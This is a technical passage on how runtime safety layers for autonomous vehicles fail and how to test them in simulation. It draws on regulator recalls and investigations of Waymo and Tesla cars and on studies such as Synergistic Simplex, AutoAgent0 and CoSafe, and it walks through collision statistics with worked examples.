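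A more recent recall involved another response that was too weak. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. In April 2026, an unoccupied car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. An engineer who only counted triggers could record this as a success, because the car detected the hazard and slowed down. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, and was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

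### Phantom braking

Drivers use the term "phantom braking" for braking in response to a hazard that does not exist. In a log, it typically appears as a brake command linked to an object that vanishes or changes classification within a few frames.

NHTSA investigated unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. When the investigation opened in February 2022, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints and covered an estimated 416,000 cars. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. By then, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covered 695,000 cars and listed 25,900 incidents in total, but no crashes or injuries.

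Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA concluded the demonstrated safety risk was low and that phantom braking did not generally create a significant risk of rear-end collisions. Tesla had updated its software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026.

This finding provides little information about a layer that can order an emergency stop. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) explains that the Tesla cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph at highway speed and did not stop completely. The braking came from cruise control and the driver-assistance software, not the separate emergency braking system.

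The more an autonomous vehicle slows down, the more room the driver behind needs. If that driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then slows down in the same way, the gap between the cars shrinks by 1.5 seconds multiplied by the drop in speed. A drop of 20 mph (9 metres per second) uses up about 13 m, while a full stop from 30 metres per second (108 km/h) uses up 45 m. A driver following 30 m behind would avoid a collision in the first case but not in the second.

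Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a single incident in which a car approaching a motorway tunnel braked to a full stop for no apparent reason. Only the automatic braking of the car behind prevented a collision, even though its driver had been keeping a normal distance.

The article also reports that VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers and businesses, advises switching such systems off temporarily in chaotic traffic. VERN argues that an experienced driver would often brake more gently. That advice depends on the driver paying attention, and the driver in Tempe was not.

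### When the layer shares the planner's mistake

In Tempe, the emergency procedure relied on the same classifications and predicted paths as the rest of the software, so it could not act until those predictions put the pedestrian in the car's way. A separate layer that uses the planner's perception has the same weakness. When that perception is wrong, the log shows no disagreement between the planner and the layer, and an engineer has to run the raw sensor data through a different detector to find the fault.

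Bansal and colleagues analyse this problem in their work on Synergistic Simplex. They represent the driving software as a graph in which each part can pass its faults to the parts that depend on it. Suppose the planner's obstacle detector and the layer's own detector share a preprocessing step, and both that step and the planner's detector are faulty. The fault then leads to a dangerous action with probability bc, where b is the chance that a faulty obstacle detector leads to a dangerous action and c is the chance that the fault also corrupts the layer's detector. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the probability is 10%. If the layer does not use the shared step, the probability in the model is zero. Synergistic Simplex therefore prohibits the layer from using anything that feeds into the detector it checks.

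The layer may use the planner's lane detection, however, because neither lane detection nor obstacle detection feeds into the other. The obstacle guarantee still holds as long as lane detection works. If both fail together, the probability of a dangerous action depends on the design. Let a be the chance that a lane fault causes one by itself, and let c now be the chance that the lane fault corrupts the layer's detector:

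| Design | Probability of a dangerous action | With a = 0.1, b = 0.5, c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | a + b − ab | 55% |
| Perception Simplex, which ignores lane data | a | 10% |
| Synergistic Simplex, which uses lane data | a + bc − abc | 19% |

Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, although with these illustrative values it nearly doubles. How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together. In their tests, one learned model produced both outputs from the same cameras and lidar, so a problem such as glare could plausibly affect both. Their analysis excludes sensor failures.

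### Fewer needless stops with lane data

The safety layer in Synergistic Simplex detects obstacles from the geometry of the lidar data. Within its stated limits, it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b tall, where the constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee covers low objects only at short range, which limits how fast the car can go and still be sure of stopping for them.

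The older Perception Simplex treats the layer's entire field of view as critical, so it may brake for an obstacle that is not in the car's lane. Synergistic Simplex uses the lane boundaries to choose a response. If the planner misses an obstacle in the car's own lane, the layer brakes. If the obstacle is in an adjacent lane, the layer only releases the throttle. It ignores anything further away.

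Bansal and colleagues compared the designs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on a road with one parked obstacle and no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the learned driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. They ran each test ten times:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Runs finished, obstacle in the car's lane | Runs finished, obstacle in a neighbouring lane | Average time of those runs |
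|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

No design hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The learned driver passed it safely in every run, so all the stops in that test were needless. Synergistic Simplex significantly reduced emergency braking, often by releasing the throttle instead, and seven of its ten runs reached the end of the route, compared with one for Perception Simplex. It stopped in the other three, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the obstacle appearing to extend slightly into the car's lane. The shorter average time means little because only one Perception Simplex run contributed to the comparison.

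The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It does not cover the oncoming car in the left turn.

### A warning the planner cannot use

In Synergistic Simplex, the layer also sends information to the planner, through the request for a new action described earlier. The end-to-end model in the CARLA tests could not accept the constraint in such a request, so in every run with an obstacle in the car's lane, the car came to a full stop and the test ended.

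Bansal and colleagues tested this direction separately in nuPlan, a simulation environment whose planner can accept constraints. There, 29 of 39 runs (74%) reached the end of the route. In the successful runs, the planner began a lane change before the car entered the zone where the layer would have braked.

The contrast with CARLA shows that a warning is useful only if the planner can respond in time. It doesn't show how much the warning contributed, because the simulators and planners differed and the paper gives no nuPlan result without the warning. No test combined the two directions of the exchange in a single driving system.

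In the left turn, a layer at the 10 m mark has 0.28 seconds before it must order braking. That is enough time for one attempt by a planner that takes 0.2 seconds to produce a new trajectory, but not by one that takes 0.3 seconds. A log of this failure shows the layer's warning, then its override, with a usable new plan arriving too late or not at all. Fixing this requires an earlier warning or a faster planner, since changing the fallback would not help. A person who has to respond also needs enough warning, and the alarm in Tempe sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

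### Switching back and forth

A layer can also undo its own intervention. It brakes until its safety condition holds again, then returns control to a planner that is still set to carry out the manoeuvre that caused the problem.

In the earlier RSS example, both cars travel at 20 m/s and the safe gap is 40.4 m. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, its speed falls to 19.6 m/s and the safe gap shrinks to 38.1 m. The actual gap has hardly changed, so the layer classifies the situation as safe and releases the brakes. The planner then accelerates at 2 m/s², the car returns to 20 m/s in 0.2 seconds, and the layer brakes again. The brakes would come on about three times a second, and the driver behind could not tell whether the car was stopping.

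Control can alternate between the planner and the safety layer every few cycles, which appears in a log as a sawtooth acceleration trace. Designers can prevent this by requiring a larger gap for releasing the brakes than for applying them, or by making each intervention last a minimum time. Either change also makes a needless intervention last longer.

Uber avoided a related problem, a conflict over the Volvo's brake module, by disabling one of the systems. The NTSB found that disabling it without fully replacing its capabilities removed a layer of redundancy and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

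### Cars that left a correct stop

Since autumn 2025, US authorities have been investigating Waymo cars that stopped correctly for school buses and then drove on too soon. Drivers must stay stopped while a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless car in Atlanta that stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its side while students were getting off.

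Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While the car was yielding to a bus, the software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it move off. The features were not new, but the problem appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The change to prediction broke a stopping rule that engineers may have had no reason to retest.

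The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had updated every affected car so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

The violations continued, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote human assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

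The two known causes are different, but in both cases the car moved off while the reason for stopping still applied. The Cruise car in San Francisco also moved again after a stop, with much worse results. In a log, this failure appears as a command to move, given while the car is stationary and the condition that triggered the stop still holds. A layer can guard against it by keeping the car stopped until that condition ends, which here means the bus has switched off its lights and retracted its arm. A remote assistant's answer could then release the car only if sensor data confirmed it. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a bus with faulty lights, but at a school bus that is a minor drawback.

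On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update was adequate (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The regulator said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the update was complete. It has not yet established what caused them.

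## Comparing driving with and without the layer in simulation

In simulation, unlike on a real road, an engineer can rerun the same scene with the layer switched off. Comparing the two runs shows the layer's effect only if nothing else differs between them, but published tests often change other things too, such as the car's sensors.

### Running the same routes twice

The engineer first freezes the planner's code, learned weights and settings. The engineer then runs each scenario once with the layer off and once with it on, using the same random seed. The seed is the number from which a simulator generates chance events, such as when a pedestrian steps out. The two runs should be identical until the layer first intervenes, or to the end if it never does. If they aren't, something else is varying, and the engineer has to find it or repeat each scenario several times.

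The runs diverge after the layer first intervenes, so the comparison requires closed-loop simulation, in which other road users react to what the car does. In a replay, the driver behind follows the recorded path whether or not the car in front has braked, so the replay cannot show whether that driver would have stopped in time. The shared seed also keeps fewer conditions the same after this point. For example, a car delayed four seconds by braking may never meet the pedestrian who stepped out in front of it in the other run.

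For every intervention, the log should record the trigger, the planned manoeuvre, the fallback the layer used and when the layer returned control. Without such records there is little to compare, as in the test of the Highway Code program RoTRA, which reported no counts.

Comparing runs with and without the layer measures its total effect. To measure what interruption contributes, the engineer needs a third set of runs with planning-time checks only. In these runs, the layer keeps the same sensors, rules and fallbacks but cannot stop a manoeuvre once the car has committed to it. Without them, the benefit of rejecting bad turns at the stop line could be wrongly attributed to interruption. Many planners replace their trajectory several times a second, so the engineer also has to define when the car is committed. In the left turn, the checks could switch off when the front bumper crosses the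 stop line and switch on again once the car has left the junction.

### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Who hit whom, including crashes between two other vehicles |
| Severity | Each party's change in velocity |
| Who bears the risk | Harm to passengers, vulnerable road users and others, kept separate |
| Rule violations | Which rule, and whether the layer or the planner caused the violation |
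| Completed routes | For each failure, whether the car crashed, got stuck or left the route |
| Needless interruptions | Interventions in manoeuvres that would have ended without harm |
| Time left | The last point to interrupt minus the moment the layer acted (negative if it acted too late) |

Severity matters because a layer could halve the number of collisions and still make the remaining ones worse. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate it from the change in velocity of each party. For party A in a collision with party B, this is

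Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car at 8 metres per second hits a stationary pedestrian who weighs 75 kg, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 7.6 metres per second and the car's by only 0.4. A curve fitted to US crash records then converts each change into a harm between 0 and 1. People inside vehicles and people without one have separate curves.

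Needless interventions are easier to identify in simulation than on the road, because the run without the layer shows what the planner would have done. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *COSAFE*, count an intervention as necessary if a violation follows within three seconds in the run without the layer. By this test, 84% of their system's interventions were necessary, and an intervention preceded 94% of the violations.

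This test is most reliable for the first intervention on a route. After that, the two runs have diverged, so the same clock time may refer to different situations. The three-second window also means that an intervention is counted as needless if it prevents a crash that was four seconds away. If the simulator can save its state, a cleaner method is to copy the scene at each intervention and let the planner finish the manoeuvre in the copy.

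Many benchmarks also report a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The score makes it easy to rank systems, but it can be similar for a car that crashed near the end of the route and one that stopped safely halfway, so an engineer judging a layer needs route completion and infraction counts reported separately.

### An invented example

Suppose an engineer runs 200 routes with the layer off and on, and collisions fall from 30 to 12. These numbers are invented. The totals hide how many routes changed, so the engineer compares each route with itself:

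| | No collision with the layer | Collision with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Collision without the layer | 22 | 8 |
| No collision without the layer | 166 | 4 |

The layer removed 22 collisions and added 4. McNemar's test uses only these 26 changed routes, since the other 174 had the same outcome both times. With b collisions removed and c added, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = 18² / 26 = 12.5

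If the layer made no difference, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 less than 5% of the time. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 4 would occur about once in 1,900 such experiments. The estimated reduction is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 14.

The same totals can be stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many collisions the layer removed and how many it added. If it had removed 18 and added none, the statistic would be 18. If it had removed all 30 and added 12, the statistic would be 7.7. Even four new collisions deserve individual attention, because if the car braked in front of somebody in all four, the layer needs a different fallback.

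If the third set of runs, with planning-time checks only, has 20 collisions, then interruption accounts for the fall from 20 to 12, less than half of the total improvement. If interruption removed 10 collisions and added 2, the statistic is 5.3. That still exceeds the usual threshold, but the evidence for interruption is much weaker than for the layer as a whole.

A system that has no collisions in simulation may still have a collision rate above zero. If the true rate is p per route, the chance of no collisions in 200 independent runs is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1.5%, so 200 clean runs are still compatible with a collision about every 67 routes. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the collision rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 of them. Five repeats of 40 routes provide less evidence than 200 different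 routes, because repeats share the same roads and hazards.

### AutoAgent0 and three driving models

*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a layer around a learned driving model whose weights stay frozen. Before a proposed trajectory reaches the controller, it has to pass an admission check, which calculates

score = C × D × P × (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the check predicts a collision and 1 otherwise. D is 0 if the trajectory ends off the road, 0.5 if it ends on the shoulder and 1 if it ends in a lane. P is 0 if the car would come within a short time of hitting a pedestrian. The terms in brackets are scores from 0 to 1 for time to collision, progress and lane keeping. A trajectory passes if it scores at least 0.43.

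This scoring gives pedestrians priority. A trajectory that fails the time-to-collision test because of another vehicle can still score 7/12, or 0.58, and pass. If the failure involves a pedestrian, P makes the score 0, however much progress the car would make. The check for predicted collisions also covers at least the next 3 seconds for pedestrians and 1.5 seconds for vehicles, and longer if the car needs more time to stop.

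If every proposal fails, a vision-language model chooses from a library of 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary software turns the choice into trajectories, and the admission check tests those too. If none passes within a limited number of attempts, the car brakes, and braking does not have to pass the check.

Once a recovery manoeuvre has begun, separate execution guards monitor it using new observations. Each manoeuvre has its own guards, which are narrower than the admission check. If a hazard appears or the car stops making progress, they can interrupt the manoeuvre, then brake or replan.

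The main test used Fail2Drive, a set of 200 routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes form 100 pairs, each with a familiar situation and a version containing something unusual, such as a wall painted to look like a road. A route counts as successful only if the car finishes it with no collision, serious delay or traffic violation. These are averages over three repeats:

| Driving model | Successful routes, model alone | Successful routes, with AutoAgent0 | Driving score, model alone | Driving score, with AutoAgent0 |
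|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 32.0% | 69.0% | 45.8 | 68.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 63.4% | 83.4% | 66.5 | 80.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 85.0% | 90.3% | 86.8 | 88.7 |

*AutoAgent0* does not report how many individual routes changed outcome, so McNemar's statistic can only be bounded. In a separate comparison on 160 of the routes, SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 102 without the layer and 134 with it. In the least favourable pairing, all 26 failures with the layer would be on routes that the model completed without it. The layer would then have gained 58 routes and lost 26, giving a statistic of 12.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement.

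The extra sensors are a more serious alternative explanation. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 drive with cameras only, but AutoAgent0 adds lidar, radar and a separate object detector. Part of that detector learned to find pedestrians and obstacles from data generated in CARLA, the simulator used for the test, and no experiment isolates the effect of this training. BridgeDrive already uses lidar and gained the least, although it also had the least room to improve.

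Tests on a second benchmark, the photorealistic NavSafe-∞, did not use the specially trained parts of the detector. SparseDriveV2's success rate still rose from 48.8% without the layer to 63.6% with it, so the special training cannot explain the whole gain. The rides became rougher, and the share of driving that met the comfort limits fell from 93% to 76%.

Several other layers in the 160-route comparison did worse than no layer. One that braked according to RSS succeeded on 55.6% of routes, compared with 63.8% for SparseDriveV2 alone. But its braking took effect only if it scored higher than the model's plan on AutoAgent0's scale. In one run with animals crossing the road, the RSS rules called for braking, but the model's plan scored higher and the car then hit something. RSS itself requires the proper response, so this comparison may underrate it.

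### What the ablations leave open

An ablation removes parts of a system to see what each one contributes. For SparseDriveV2, *AutoAgent0* adds the parts one at a time:

| Version | Successful routes | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
| With the admission check, braking if it fails | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| Also correcting the list of detected objects | 74.0% | 5.0 |
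| Also using recovery manoeuvres (the full system) | 83.4% | 14.5 |
| Full system with perfect object data | 90.3% | 11.0 |

The admission check prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but fewer routes succeeded because the car often stopped and did not move again. Recovery manoeuvres got it moving, but the full system had nearly three times as many collisions as the version that could only brake, because moving past an obstacle creates chances to hit something. Choosing the manoeuvres at random was worse still, with 21 collisions per 100 routes and slightly fewer successes than braking alone.

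None of these versions isolates the effect of the execution guards, because none keeps the recovery manoeuvres and switches off only the guards that can interrupt them. A version that did would let every recovery manoeuvre finish once it had passed the admission check.

The row for the admission check doesn't separate planning from execution either. With SparseDriveV2, the system replans 20 times per simulated second, so the check tests new proposals both before and during a turn, and rejecting one mid-turn is an interruption. The results support adding such a layer, but they do not show how much of the benefit comes from stopping manoeuvres already under way.

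A smaller test varied the admission threshold on 34 routes. At 0.43, there were two collisions and two routes ran out of time. At 0.84, there were no collisions, but 12 routes ran out of time. With only 34 runs, the true collision rate at 0.84 could still be as high as about 8%. Collisions rose from two to five when the threshold was raised from 0.43 to 0.45, although a stricter check should reject more of the dangerous plans. Differences that small are probably noise, so the test is better evidence for the broad trade-off between crashing and getting stuck than for the exact value of 0.43.

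### Collisions that became stops

Most of the routes that AutoAgent0 newly completed had previously ended in a collision. It almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. In some other cases, the car stopped instead of colliding, especially where it needed to steer around something and no permitted manoeuvre fitted the space.

To limit computation, the AutoAgent0 tests ended each route after 180 simulated seconds and counted a car that had not finished by then as stuck. In a timing test on all 200 routes, with a smaller vision-language model, the car got stuck on 19 routes without the layer and 21 with it, including nine routes where it got stuck both times. With the layer, the car finished 10 routes it had not finished before but got stuck on 12 it had, which gives a McNemar statistic of only 0.2. A stop is usually better than a crash, but these totals do not distinguish a car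 waiting safely in its lane from one stopped across a junction.

The simulator also paused while the system waited for a recovery manoeuvre, giving the layer time that it would not have in a real car. With Claude Opus 5, the vision-language model used in the main tests, a typical request took 4.7 seconds. A real car at 8 metres per second would travel about 38 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that its safety gains do not demonstrate protection during such a delay.

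A five-second calculation matters little when the car is already stopped behind an obstacle, but it would finish far too late in the left turn, where the layer has 0.28 seconds to decide at the 10 m mark. Even the faster parts were too slow for the simulated car, which needed a new command every 0.05 seconds. The driving model typically took 0.4 seconds to plan on the shared processors used for the measurements, and the admission check took 0.08 seconds. A fairer test would keep traffic moving during every calculation while the car brakes or follows its last approved trajectory.

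### Interrupting several cars together

Two automated cars that meet at a junction can each brake for the other and then wait indefinitely. A layer that monitors only its own car may not detect the deadlock, since both cars are stationary and safe. CoSafe, a system built by Wang and colleagues, therefore moves the decision to a roadside unit that communicates with all the participating cars.

At each time step, the unit combines the cars' sensor data with its own and predicts the next three seconds. It checks for likely collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks and cars that have stalled for no good reason. Cars with safe plans continue unchanged. For the others, it generates candidate trajectories and searches for the best-scoring conflict-free combination. It also records which car it told to yield, so the order does not flip between steps. If it finds no better combination, it brakes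 all the cars it has taken over.

The tests covered seven driving systems on 46 CARLA routes, each with two to eight automated cars and other traffic. Wang and colleagues ran everything five times and reported averages. For three of the systems, they also tested ARGUS, an existing layer that protects each car separately:

| Driving system | Collisions: no layer / ARGUS / CoSafe | Deadlocks: no layer / ARGUS / CoSafe |
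|---|---|---|
| TCP | 21 / 10 / 2 | 4 / 6 / 1 |
| UniAD | 142 / 25 / 12 | 9 / 18 / 2 |
| VAD | 133 / 26 / 6 | 1 / 16 / 5 |

ARGUS prevented most collisions but nearly tripled the total number of deadlocks, from 14 to 40. CoSafe reduced both totals, though VAD had more deadlocks with CoSafe than with no layer. Wang and colleagues explain that the remaining cases mostly arose when cars were already too close to resolve the conflict by moving forward. CoSafe cannot make them reverse, so it stops them all.

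With the layer, collisions across the seven systems fell from 371 to 30, a reduction of 92%. That reduction mostly reflects UniAD and VAD, which crashed very often and accounted for 275 of the collisions without the layer. Autoware had only two collisions without the layer. Its main problem was deadlock, which fell from 21 cases to 3.

In an ablation with TCP, each endangered car received the replacement trajectory that was best for it alone, and collisions rose to 82, almost four times as many as with no layer. Coordination matters because an interruption that would be safe if other cars continued as planned can be dangerous if the layer redirects them too. In another version, the unit used only its own sensors, and there were 14 collisions instead of 2, so much of CoSafe's benefit depends on shared sensor data.

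The system also tolerated imperfect communication. Delaying its messages by half a second raised TCP's collisions from 2 to 6, still well below the 21 without the layer. When 30% of the messages were lost, TCP had 3 collisions.

Like AutoAgent0, CoSafe rechecks plans throughout each manoeuvre. No experiment tests it with only the checks made before a manoeuvre begins, so it is impossible to tell how much of its gains come from better plans and how much from timely interruptions. It also requires roadside equipment and cars that follow its instructions, so the results do not carry over to a layer inside a single car.

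### Changing the planner or its training

Ethical criteria can also go into the planner itself. In the approach that Geisslinger and colleagues take, the planner samples many trajectories at each time step. For each trajectory, it estimates the risk to every road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm. It rejects those above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative. It then compares the rest by comfort, progress and a risk cost:

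J = w_B (J_B − J_R) + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

J_B is the average risk, J_E measures how unequally the risk is spread, and J_M depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. J_R gives less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger. Society should choose the weights w, which are all equal in the tests.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared this ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of recorded and hand-made traffic situations. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of people, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one and added only a little to the car's own risk. In the simulated crashes, the difference in harm to other road users largely disappeared. Geisslinger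 and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to inaccuracies in the risk model.

The simulated road users also did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term and could not show what happens when a driver behind has to respond to sudden braking.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, use a similar risk cost during training instead. Their driving policy learns by trial and error to make progress smoothly while keeping its accumulated risk cost below a limit. It trained on 1,300 scenarios built from Waymo's recordings and drove 75 others in the test. With the strictest limit, the average risks on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

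| Cost used in training | Risk to others | Risk to the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Risk to the ego vehicle only | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Risk to everyone | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the car, but this held for only two of the three limits they tried. With the loosest limit, the selfish policy put the car at lower risk than the ethical policy did. The difference between the two policies in the table is also small compared with the variation in the results, about ±0.07 for the risk to others. As in the cyclist experiment described earlier, the measure of success is closely related to the quantity the system had to improve. Counts of collisions and injuries would be more independent evidence.

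These studies test the effect of retraining the car's driving policy rather than adding a layer. Retraining changes how the car drives everywhere, so researchers can't examine a single intervention or switch the change off for one turn. However, it can keep the car out of situations where a layer would have to act. In one of Li and Okhrin's left-turn scenarios, the policy with no ethical cost let the time to collision fall to 0.4 seconds, while the ethical policy yielded with much less risk.

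An engineer can combine the approaches by testing the old and new planners, each with and without the layer. This would show whether the layer still helps once the planner has improved. BridgeDrive's small gain suggests that the layer may help less with a better planner.

### Choosing scenarios and judging realism

A benchmark made of difficult situations is efficient because ordinary driving produces few crashes to prevent, but it measures needless interruptions poorly, since these happen mostly when nothing is wrong. Fail2Drive partly addresses this by matching unusual routes with familiar versions. With the layer, BridgeDrive's success rate rose from 75.0% to 85.3% on the unusual routes, but only from 95.0% to 95.3% on the familiar ones.

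Another invented example shows how a layer that prevents collisions on difficult test routes can fail to reduce the total once ordinary driving is included. Suppose the layer prevents 9 collisions per 100 turns on the difficult routes, and one turn in 1,000 on the road resembles those. Over 100,000 turns, it prevents 9 collisions. If it also stops the car needlessly in 1% of the ordinary turns, and one in 100 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, it causes about 10. The new collisions might be much less severe, but the total would not fall. The engineer therefore also needs a large set of ordinary routes and an estimate of how often each kind of situation occurs.

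Choosing routes because the planner crashed on them also exaggerates the benefit. Some of those crashes depended on unlucky timing and would not happen again even with the layer off. Fixing the list of routes in advance avoids this, as does running both versions again with new seeds. The engineer should also set the layer's thresholds on routes that are not used in the final comparison. *AutoAgent0* does this for one of the competing layers, reserving 40 routes to calibrate it and excluding them from the results.

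Perfect perception also makes simulated results too optimistic. Replacing AutoAgent0's detected objects with the simulator's own data raised its success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%. Li and Okhrin give their policy accurate information about nearby road users throughout, so their results do not show how it would cope with missed or late detections. Tests of interruption especially need realistic sensor delays, because a layer that receives information instantly will rarely appear to intervene too late.

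The comparison depends just as much on how the simulated drivers behave. Even a needless emergency stop looks harmless if the drivers behind brake instantly, while almost every stop causes a crash if they never react. The engineer can vary their reaction times, their following distances and the grip of the road, and repeat the comparison for each combination. A layer is not ready for traffic if it reduces collisions only when following drivers react within half a second.

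The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that safe driving on a benchmark does not assure safety in operation. It finds that most published work on end-to-end driving improves benchmark results without giving formal guarantees, though it predicts that practical systems will need a layer that monitors or constrains the learned planner. An engineer can test a simulated gain by reproducing a sample of the logged interruptions on a track, with dummy vehicles like the one Pek and Althoff used. If the real car takes longer to react or stop than the simulated one, the engineer can correct the simulated times and rerun the comparison.
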